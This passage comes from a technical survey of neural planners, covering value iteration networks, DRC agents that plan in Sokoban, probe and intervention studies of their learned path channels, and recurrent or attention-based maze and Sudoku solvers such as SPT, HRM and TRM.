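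Such a grid can still help the agent find a path to the next box, but it cannot directly represent what happens after a push, because the push changes which cells are open. Guez and colleagues adapted the VIN by adding an encoder for the screen image and replacing the agent's position with a learned attention mask. They tried 102 combinations of settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the low score.

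The lack of memory between moves is also unlikely to be the main reason, since the convolutional network and the ResNet had none either. The remaining explanations are the mismatch between the grid and the states, and the VIN's small size. The experiment shows that a planner for the wrong state space can be worse than no planner, which is useful to know when the right state space is unclear. It is weak evidence of how well VINs plan where their assumptions hold. The 32×32 maps are a fairer test of that, and the two designs finished two points apart on them.

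The DRC also has a grid of cells, so the mismatch alone did not make Sokoban unsolvable for it. Its cells hold large vectors with no fixed meaning, and the network could learn to use them for something other than values.

### Gates, layers and ticks

Lee and colleagues had not tested a large recurrent state without gates, but Guez and colleagues did. They replaced each ConvLSTM with a plain convolutional update,

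$$h \leftarrow \tanh(\text{convolutions of the inputs and } h),$$

which keeps the 32 numbers per cell and bounds them between −1 and 1. Training became unstable, with large differences between runs. When they multiplied the result by a single learned gate, performance came very close to that of the full ConvLSTM.

Gates therefore help even when the state is large and bounded. The number of weights is a less likely explanation, because the single-gate version did almost as well as the ConvLSTM with half as many weights. The single-gate version also had no separate memory to carry information through unchanged. The usual explanation of why gates prevent vanishing gradients relies on such a memory, so it may be incomplete here.

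Guez and colleagues also compared ways of arranging nine layers of computation. One layer repeated nine times was less effective than DRC(3,3). Nine different layers learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached a similar final score, and did slightly better on a harder set of levels (94% against 91.5%). Repeating the same update therefore provides depth with fewer parameters, but it isn't necessary for doing well on Sokoban.

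Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, trained graph networks with standard actor-critic methods on classical planning problems such as stacking blocks. The policies generalised almost as well as those from combinatorial solvers. The remaining failures came from limits on what graph networks can express and from domains where no general policy can be optimal. Unlike the VIN's failures, they had little to do with training.

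### Small training sets and extra thinking time

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should generalise to new situations, learn from limited data and perform better with more computation time.

To test the first two, they trained DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1) on training sets of 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000 levels, the larger network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. One would normally expect the larger network to overfit more. It has only about 290,000 more weights, but it does roughly three times as much computation per move, which may favour learning a procedure over memorising answers. The larger network also generalised better when both learned by imitation, so better exploration can't be the whole reason.

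On boards with seven boxes instead of four, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. Weber and colleagues had reported a loss of 34% for Imagination-Augmented Agents.

For the third test, the researchers made trained agents wait up to ten steps before their first move. Waiting doesn't change the board, but the network keeps computing. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the DRC's success rate by about 5%, while an LSTM without a grid did not improve.

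Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the extra time prevented greedy pushes that blocked the rest of the solution. In levels that the agent solved only after thinking for six steps, it would otherwise have placed its first box about four steps too early.

The agent had also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles, mostly within the first few moves. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. A VIN cannot give itself more time, because its designer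 fixes the number of updates.

### Reading plans from the network's activations

An agent could show all of this behaviour with complicated rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore examined the internals of a DRC(3,3). They required evidence that the network forms plans, that it evaluates them, and that the plans influence its moves.

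To find plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square, and in which direction. Each probe had 160 weights and read only the 32 memory values at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board, so the network must have computed the information they used.

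The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, a route that led nowhere disappeared and a longer one replaced it. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that a network is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, although the task requires no planning. A probe might also detect information that the network contains but never uses.

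Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for the agent and 200 for a box. At each square of the short route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's memory. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction of that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these vectors with random ones of similar size.

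| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% ± 0.0 | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% ± 2.4 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The interventions specified only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest, and the probes showed it forming a new plan. The random vectors are an imperfect control because, given a spread of 37.9 points, at least one of the five sets must have succeeded more than half the time. This suggests that almost any strong disturbance on the short route can sometimes drive the agent off it, though the probe vectors were much more reliable.

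The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of selected examples. The levels used for the interventions were also simple and handmade. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own planned steps, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%, which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

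Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans. Without internet access, the research agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had taken from the paper by Bush and colleagues. They did best at finding plan representations and worse at causal interventions, and they did not discover the Sokoban agent's bidirectional search.

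### The learned algorithm

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, confirmed by examining the weights that the network searches from both ends. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state in a DRC(3,3) and found that 59 of them, which they call "path channels", store parts of the plan. In a typical path channel, a high value in a square means that a box there will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions.

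Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%. Erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels, so the path channels mattered much more, but the others also had some effect.

The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board put a first arrow next to each box, the agent and each target.
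2. "Plan extension kernels" lengthen a route by one square per convolution, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along the route and weaken it, which allows another route to develop.
4. Where several directions compete in one square, each suppresses the others until the strongest remains.

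Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative numbers at obstacles positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Over 512 levels, the change kept failed routes from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They also found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four other training runs. The competition had appeared after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training.

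The 2025 analysis also changed an earlier conclusion. In 2024, the group had found no sign that the network compares several plans, though the researchers had low confidence in that result. In 2025, they found levels where the network represents two complete routes at once and one suppresses the other. When they removed the connections between the two directions, both routes survived.

The account still doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. It also covers only one architecture and one game. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a second game, Mini PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

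### Similarities to value iteration

The learned algorithm repeats one local update, as value iteration does on a grid, and information from the goal spreads backwards square by square. The extension kernels have large weights in the direction of a move and weights near zero elsewhere. For the particle task, Tamar and colleagues set their VIN's kernels to this form by hand. The competition between directions resembles a maximum over actions, but it is gradual, so losing directions can still receive a gradient, unlike in a VIN.

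But the network stores directions instead of expected rewards, and it also searches forwards from the boxes. It develops only candidate routes instead of computing a value for every arrangement of the board. This lets it work with 100 squares where exact value iteration would need millions of states, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

Value iteration favors short routes because it discounts distant rewards or adds a penalty for each step. The network's path channels contain no such penalty, and a short route normally wins because it is the first to connect a box to a target. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by starting the network with two unfinished routes, of 13 and 7 moves, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

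Both methods have trouble carrying signals over long distances. On boards much larger than the training boards, the DRC's routes faded after about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 squares instead of 15×15, and a 40×40 level it had previously failed. With a factor of 1.4, the activations on one 40×40 board became chaotic. This resembles the problem of choosing $w$ in the corridor, where a weight slightly too small loses the signal and one too large makes it grow out of control.

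Taufeeque and colleagues have a safety reason for studying this network, since a system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning could acquire a goal that differs from the one it was trained on. In 2025, they presented the DRC as a working example of such a system because its path channels act partly like a value function but ignore the penalty for each step, a difference they consider harmless. The example depends on treating the strength of a route as a value, and they acknowledge that this strength differs from an ordinary value function in several ways.

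### Recurrence at equal computing cost

In the original comparisons, the DRC differed from the other networks in size, depth and memory at once. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, isolated the effect of carrying the state from move to move. They trained ConvLSTM agents with and without a carried state, using about the same amount of computation per move for both. Networks with fewer layers had wider layers or more parallel blocks per layer. The agents ran through their layers once per move, without extra ticks. The table gives the share of 1,000 Sokoban test levels solved after 50 million training steps, for the largest computing budget.

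| Layers | State carried over | State reset every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

With a carried state, a single layer was enough to solve 96.2% of levels, whereas a network without one had to finish planning within one move and needed many layers. Probes like those of Bush and colleagues showed that a two-layer network began with a less complete plan than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves. The ConvLSTM design may favour agents that carry a state, but Anokhin and colleagues also saw performance saturate at low depth with a simpler convolutional block.

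Adding more layers eventually made the recurrent agents worse. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation difficulties may be part of the reason. In a 16-layer agent, backpropagation through 20 moves passes through 320 layers. Non-recurrent agents with 16 layers trained well, so the problem seems to come from combining many layers with many moves. As with the VIN, adding computation that should help a planner can make it harder to train.

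Repeated computation can also help within a single move. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that applies one block repeatedly until its move probabilities settle. On Sokoban levels, it succeeded about twice as often as a transformer with separate weights for each layer and 16 times as many parameters. Across 20 robot manipulation tasks, the two performed about equally on average. In the Sokoban levels it solved, the looped transformer used more repeats when more pushes remained, and probes predicted the best future pushes more accurately after each repeat.

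## Attention and repeated-refinement networks on planning tasks

Convolutional planners need many updates to plan for distant goals. A transformer's attention layers let any cell use information from any other in a single step, which could make the network much shallower. Other networks stay deep and repeat one block many times, as a VIN does, but their block has no Bellman update.

### Attention between distant cells

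An attention layer computes three vectors from each cell's current contents: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a content vector $u$. The output for cell $i$ is a weighted sum over all cells $j$ of the map:

$$o_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Cell $i$ reads mostly from cells whose keys match its query. As in DT-VIN, the weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the map, but they cover the whole map instead of a 3×3 patch.

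Chaplot, Pathak and Malik (2021), in *Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers*, argue that with attention, the number of steps a planner needs depends on the number of obstacles and not on the length of the route. If nothing stands between two cells, their positions alone determine the distance between them, so a network can pass a value from one to the other in one step. This helps most in open rooms and much less in winding mazes, where every turn blocks the direct line.

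Attention layers can also join short routes into longer ones. According to a theorem by Ye and colleagues, a simplified seven-layer transformer could detect connections up to 2,187 steps long, which is longer than any route in DT-VIN's mazes. In training, however, their transformers often learned a heuristic shortcut instead of joining routes.

Attention between every pair of cells takes much more memory than local kernels. A 50×50 map has 2,500 cells, so one set of attention weights contains 6.25 million numbers, compared with 22,500 for a separate 3×3 kernel in every cell. Doubling the map's width and height multiplies the number of attention weights by 16.

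### Spatial Planning Transformers

The Spatial Planning Transformer (SPT) of Chaplot and colleagues turns each cell's two inputs, obstacle and goal, into a vector of 64 numbers and adds a code for the cell's position. Five transformer layers then process the vectors, and the number of layers stays the same for any map size. A final layer predicts each cell's distance to the goal in moves, and the agent steps to the neighbour with the lowest prediction. During training, Dijkstra's algorithm supplies the correct distance for every cell.

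For each setting, Chaplot and colleagues generated 100,000 training maps with at most five obstacles each. The table gives the share of cells on new maps where each network's move was optimal. In the robot arm tasks, opposite edges of the map connect because joint angles wrap around.

| | 15×15 | 30×30 | 50×50 | Arm, 18×18 | Arm, 36×36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 86.2% | 83.6% | 80.8% | 75.1% | 74.3% |
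| GPPN | 97.1% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| SPT | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

SPT's lead grows with the size of the map, but Chaplot and colleagues limited the baselines' depth so that they took no more than about 10% longer to run than SPT. In their examples on 30×30 maps, the VIN had 30 updates and the GPPN 20, while opposite corners of an empty map are 58 moves apart. Unless the kernels were wide, neither network could have responded to the most distant goals. The comparison shows what each network can do in a fixed time, which matters in practice, but it is weak evidence about how well they would plan with enough updates. On the arm tasks, the baselines' convolutions also couldn't pass information across the edges of the map, though different padding would have allowed this.

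On navigation maps with 15 to 20 obstacles, SPT lost between 5.7 and 7.4 percentage points and the GPPN lost between 6.2 and 7.1. If SPT needs more steps when there are more obstacles, five layers should eventually be too few. But the GPPN had similar losses, which suggests that the main difficulty here was that the maps were unfamiliar.

Chaplot and colleagues then froze the trained planners and used them to train a second network to infer the map from images. They trained it only on distances to the goal, without correct maps, so its entire training signal passed through the planner. For the robot arm, 98.4% of moves were correct with SPT, 82.1% with the GPPN and 66.5% with the VIN. When training used distances along only five routes per map, the predicted maps became much less accurate (80.2% of cells correct instead of 99.0%), but 97.2% of moves were still correct. The network had learned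 only the parts of the map that affect the distances, much as a VIN does with its latent MDP.

Two other groups could not reproduce SPT's accuracy. Ranjan, Bhakta and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Differentiable Spatial Planning using Transformers*, wrote their own version because the code was not public. It chose the optimal move in 84.4% of cells on 15×15 maps, below the published result for the VIN. They suspect that their accuracy measure differed from the original, and their results support this. A larger version more than halved the error in the predicted distances but raised accuracy only to 85.1%, which suggests that the measure counted some correct moves as wrong. The measure is less likely to explain why increasing the number of transformer layers from 8 to 12 cut accuracy from 85.0% to 52.3% and raised the error in the distances about 40-fold. Deep planners can therefore be hard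 to train even with attention, although attention may reduce the depth they need.

In *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, Zhao, Xu and Wong report that their copy of SPT also worked poorly, even without implicit differentiation. The implicit version repeated a single attention layer up to 15 times, but unlike their other planners, it didn't receive the map again at each step. They suspect that attention layers tend to learn arbitrary outputs because the layers are so expressive. Having less training data may also have hurt performance, since their standard experiments used 10,000 training maps, a tenth as many as Chaplot and colleagues had.

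### Running longer on larger mazes

SPT has five different layers, so it does the same number of steps on an easy map as on a hard one. A network that repeats one block can run for longer when the problem is harder. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues trained convolutional networks of this kind, known as deep-thinking networks, on small mazes and tested them on large ones. The maze task came from *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which calls 9×9 mazes small and 13×13 mazes large. The network takes a picture of the maze and marks the pixels on the best path, and a single wrong pixel counts as a failure.

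After training with 20 repetitions, or 84 layers in all, the networks solved about half of the large mazes. Five extra repetitions at test time raised this to more than 70%. Ordinary networks of the same depth, with separate weights for each layer, did worse on the large mazes.

This training doesn't prevent the network from losing information about the maze as it computes, or from learning steps that only work at a particular repetition. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues added a fix for each problem. With recall, the block receives the original maze again at every repetition. Progressive loss first runs the network for a random number of repetitions without recording gradients, then trains it to reach the solution within a further random number of repetitions. Since the starting point varies, the block has to learn a step that improves any partial answer.

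*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) describes tests of a released network with both features, trained on 9×9 mazes with 30 repetitions. The network solved all 32 test mazes of that size at every repetition from 25 to 120, so running it for longer than in training did no harm. The average pixel settled on its final answer after 6.2 repetitions in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 in 33×33 mazes. The number of repetitions needed grew roughly in proportion to maze width, as expected if information spreads locally.

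In another test, the researchers froze each pixel's internal state as soon as its answer had settled, and the network then solved none of the 9×9 mazes. Even after its own answer is final, a pixel apparently keeps passing on information that other pixels need. The evidence isn't conclusive, because 2.9% of the frozen pixels still changed their answers, which is enough to make many mazes fail when a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is correct.

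### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built DT-VIN, combined repetition with attention. They also introduced Maze-Hard, a set of 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells whose shortest paths are more than 110 moves long. The network reads the whole maze and outputs the whole route at once.

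The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) consists of two four-layer transformers. One updates a state $z_L$ often, and the other updates a state $z_H$ more rarely. With $x$ as the encoded maze, a cycle consists of two updates of the first state and one of the second:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x) \;\text{ twice}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_L + z_H).$$

Each segment consists of two cycles, after which an output layer computes the route from $z_H$. The HRM runs for up to 16 segments, each starting from the final state of the previous one, for a total of up to 384 layers.

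Gradients pass through very few of those layers. After every segment, training compares the predicted route with the correct one and adjusts the weights, a procedure called deep supervision. The next segment treats the state it receives as a fixed input, so no gradient passes back into earlier segments. Within a segment, gradients pass only through the last call of each transformer. An extra output learns when to stop, so training can move on early from examples the network has already solved.

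Guan Wang and colleagues justify the short gradient with the fixed-point formula from deep equilibrium models, replacing its inverse with the identity matrix. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, objects that the formula requires a fixed point, but the HRM applies it after only four calls. Even in the longer runs that Guan Wang and colleagues plotted, the states were still changing noticeably.

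### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one network with only two layers. It keeps a current answer $y$ and a working state $z$, and a cycle updates them as follows:

$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \;\text{ six times}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z).$$

Each segment has three cycles. The first two run without gradients, and training backpropagates through all seven calls of the third. Gradients therefore pass through 14 of the segment's 42 layers. A full run of 16 segments has 672 layers.

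On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles that also has 1,000 training examples, the TRM solved 87.4% of test puzzles with the longer gradient but only 56.5% with the HRM's one-step gradient. Solving for a real fixed point slowed training and gave worse results on new puzzles. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also considered the one-step gradient too crude for small networks with few examples.

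On Maze-Hard, the TRM scored 85.3% with 7 million weights, and the HRM scored 74.5% with 27 million. A transformer of the HRM's size that produced its answer in a single pass scored 0%. A TRM that used a fixed table of learned weights between positions instead of attention also scored 0%, although it did better than the attention version on Sudoku. The table has separate weights for every pair of the 900 cells, so what it learns about a wall in one place doesn't carry over to another, and 1,000 mazes are probably too few to learn each place separately.

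### Faulty labels and equally short routes

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) identifies a fault in the TRM's training code for mazes. The code rotates and reflects each maze to produce eight versions, and transforms the correct path along with it. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the reference path is the one that a particular search algorithm found. On a rotated maze, that algorithm may choose a different path from the rotated reference path, so the transformed paths don't always follow the rule that the test set uses.

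The TRM scored 84.6% without the extra versions, 11.7% with the faulty paths and 94.5% with recomputed paths. The published 85.3% is so close to 84.6% that it probably came from training without the extra versions, although *Less is More* describes using all eight. Correcting the labels improved the score by nearly as much as replacing the HRM with the TRM had.

Maze-Hard scores also depend on which of several valid paths a network chooses. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the TRM's answers marked wrong were valid solutions that differed from the reference path. Some of the improvement with recomputed paths may therefore come from better guesses about which path the search algorithm chose, rather than from better planning. *Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using Maze-Unique,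 a set of mazes with exactly one solution each.

The TRM was also sensitive to the random seed. The 94.5% is the average score of the best checkpoint from each of two runs, selected using the test mazes. By the end of training, one run still scored 93.8%, but the other had dropped to 72.1%.

### Which part does the work

Several groups have studied the components of the HRM and TRM, mostly on tasks other than mazes. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports experiments on grid puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Replacing the HRM's two-level design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, inside the same training loop, lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points. The number of segments mattered far more. Training with two segments instead of one raised accuracy by 13 points, and training with eight doubled it.

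Much of that benefit comes from training rather than from longer computation at test time. A network trained with up to 16 segments but run with only one at test time beat a network trained with one segment by more than 15 points. *What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) found something similar within the TRM's segments, where a single cycle scored 35.75% on the same type of puzzle and the full number of cycles scored 36.00%.

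In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a recurrent transformer on Sudoku without the HRM's two levels. Its best checkpoint solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles, close to the HRM's published 55.0%, but two epochs later the model solved only 25.4%. The two levels therefore seem unnecessary for a good score, but something still has to keep training stable.

Mazes may need less refinement than Sudoku. Krishna and colleagues found that the TRM solves most Maze-Hard mazes within the first few steps of its outer loop. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the HRM's internal path to a solution is also simpler on mazes. But three TRM segments contain 126 layers, enough to cover a 110-move route at one cell per layer, so solving a maze in a few steps doesn't prove that attention carries information across it in long jumps.

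Guan Wang and colleagues plotted the HRM's intermediate answers and described the network as exploring several routes at once, dropping the blocked ones, and then refining an outline of the solution. This resembles the algorithm found in the DRC, but researchers tested the DRC's plans with interventions, whereas the evidence for the HRM consists only of example plots.

### A single state with slow and fast parts

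Jolicoeur-Martineau had tried merging the TRM's two states into one, which lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 71.9%. Glass and colleagues made a single state work by changing how it updates:

$$s \leftarrow (1-a)\odot s + a \odot f\big(\text{norm}(s) + x\big).$$

Each entry of $a$ is a rate between 0 and 1 that the designer sets in advance, so $1-a$ acts as a fixed forget gate. The function $\text{norm}$ rescales the state to a standard size. A state entry with rate 1 keeps only the newest result, while one with rate 1/49 still holds about 65% of its old contents after the 21 updates of a Sudoku segment. The output layer uses only the half of the state with the lower rates.

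Over two seeds, this network averaged 91.2% on Sudoku-Extreme at the end of training, compared with 77.3% for the TRM. It scored 81.9% when every entry had the same rate of 1/7, and 55.0% without averaging. On Maze-Hard, it matched the TRM's best checkpoints (94.2% and 94.5%) but kept its accuracy in both runs, finishing at 94.3% and 92.2%.

### The strongest results on 30×30 mazes

*Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaced attention with messages between neighbouring open cells. Each cell has a GRU with the same weights. The network is trained like a TRM, with deep supervision and truncated gradients. With only 32,000 weights, it solved 99.9% of Maze-Unique test mazes in one attempt. When it made 64 attempts with added noise and chose the one it rated most likely to be correct, it solved all of them.

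Its graph connects only open cells, so unlike the TRM it doesn't have to learn what a wall does. That advantage alone can't explain the result, because a recurrent graph network of the same shape and size, trained by ordinary backpropagation through every step, solved 5.8%. The two networks differ mainly in how they were trained, although Salvatori and colleagues also added a separate answer state.

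Shortened gradients work less well on long routes. A training segment for these mazes had 24 cycles of eight message rounds. In a variant that fixes parts of the answer as it goes, accuracy exceeded 99% for every network size only with the longest stretch of gradient that Salvatori and colleagues tested. Zhao, Xu and Wong had needed just 15 backward iterations on 49×49 maps, perhaps because those maps were random grids of obstacles, where many tasks have short solutions.

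Because all cells share the same weights, the trained network can also run on larger mazes. Trained only on 30×30 mazes and run for 2,048 segments per maze, it solved 81% of 90×90 mazes and 47% of 120×120 mazes. It did much worse when its own stopping signal determined how long it ran, so that signal did not generalize well to larger mazes.

### Comparisons with VIN-type planners

Only the SPT experiments compare one of these networks directly with a VIN. DT-VIN's 35×35 mazes come closest to Maze-Hard in size and path length, but a DT-VIN agent succeeds if it reaches the goal by any route, while a Maze-Hard prediction must match the entire reference route. Maze-Hard also provides one route through each of 1,000 training mazes, whereas Lee and colleagues used at least 10,000 training mazes and gave their planners the correct moves for every cell.

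Although attention has a longer reach, the TRM and DT-VIN use similar amounts of computation. The TRM can run through 672 layers, and DT-VIN used 600 updates on its 35×35 mazes. DT-VIN's results on 100×100 mazes and the message-passing network's on 90×90 mazes measure different abilities, because only DT-VIN had trained on mazes of the full size.

### Devices that recur across designs

Although their updates differ, these networks and the VIN's successors rely on many of the same measures to make deep computation trainable.

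| Device | Planners derived from the VIN | Repeated-refinement networks |
|---|---|---|
| A path that carries information through many steps | Gates in the GPPN, filter gates in Highway VIN | Skip connections in the TRM, slow averages, GRU states |
| Limits on the size of the numbers | Softmax kernels in DT-VIN | Normalisation in the HRM and TRM |
| The input again at every step | The VIN's reward map | Recall, the encoded maze in the HRM and TRM |
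| Losses at intermediate steps | DT-VIN's adaptive highway loss | Deep supervision |
| A short path for gradients | Implicit differentiation with 15 backward iterations | Gradient cuts between and within segments |

Repeating the input is not always necessary, since the GPPN did well with up to 56 updates after reading the map only once. Repetition matters more when a network runs for longer than it did in training, because information about the maze has more time to fade.

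DT-VIN did worse when an intermediate loss applied to updates that information about the goal could not yet have reached. The TRM's loss applies from the first segment onwards, whatever the length of the route. This does no obvious harm, probably because a segment contains dozens of attention layers, so information can cross the whole maze before the first loss.

Some of these techniques also solve a different problem in each group of networks. VINs often failed to fit their own training mazes. Without its slow averages, the single-state network of Glass and colleagues overfitted, solving 99.3% of its training puzzles but 55.0% of new ones. Gradient descent easily found weights that fitted the data, but with 1,000 original puzzles, most of those weights did not encode a general method for solving them.
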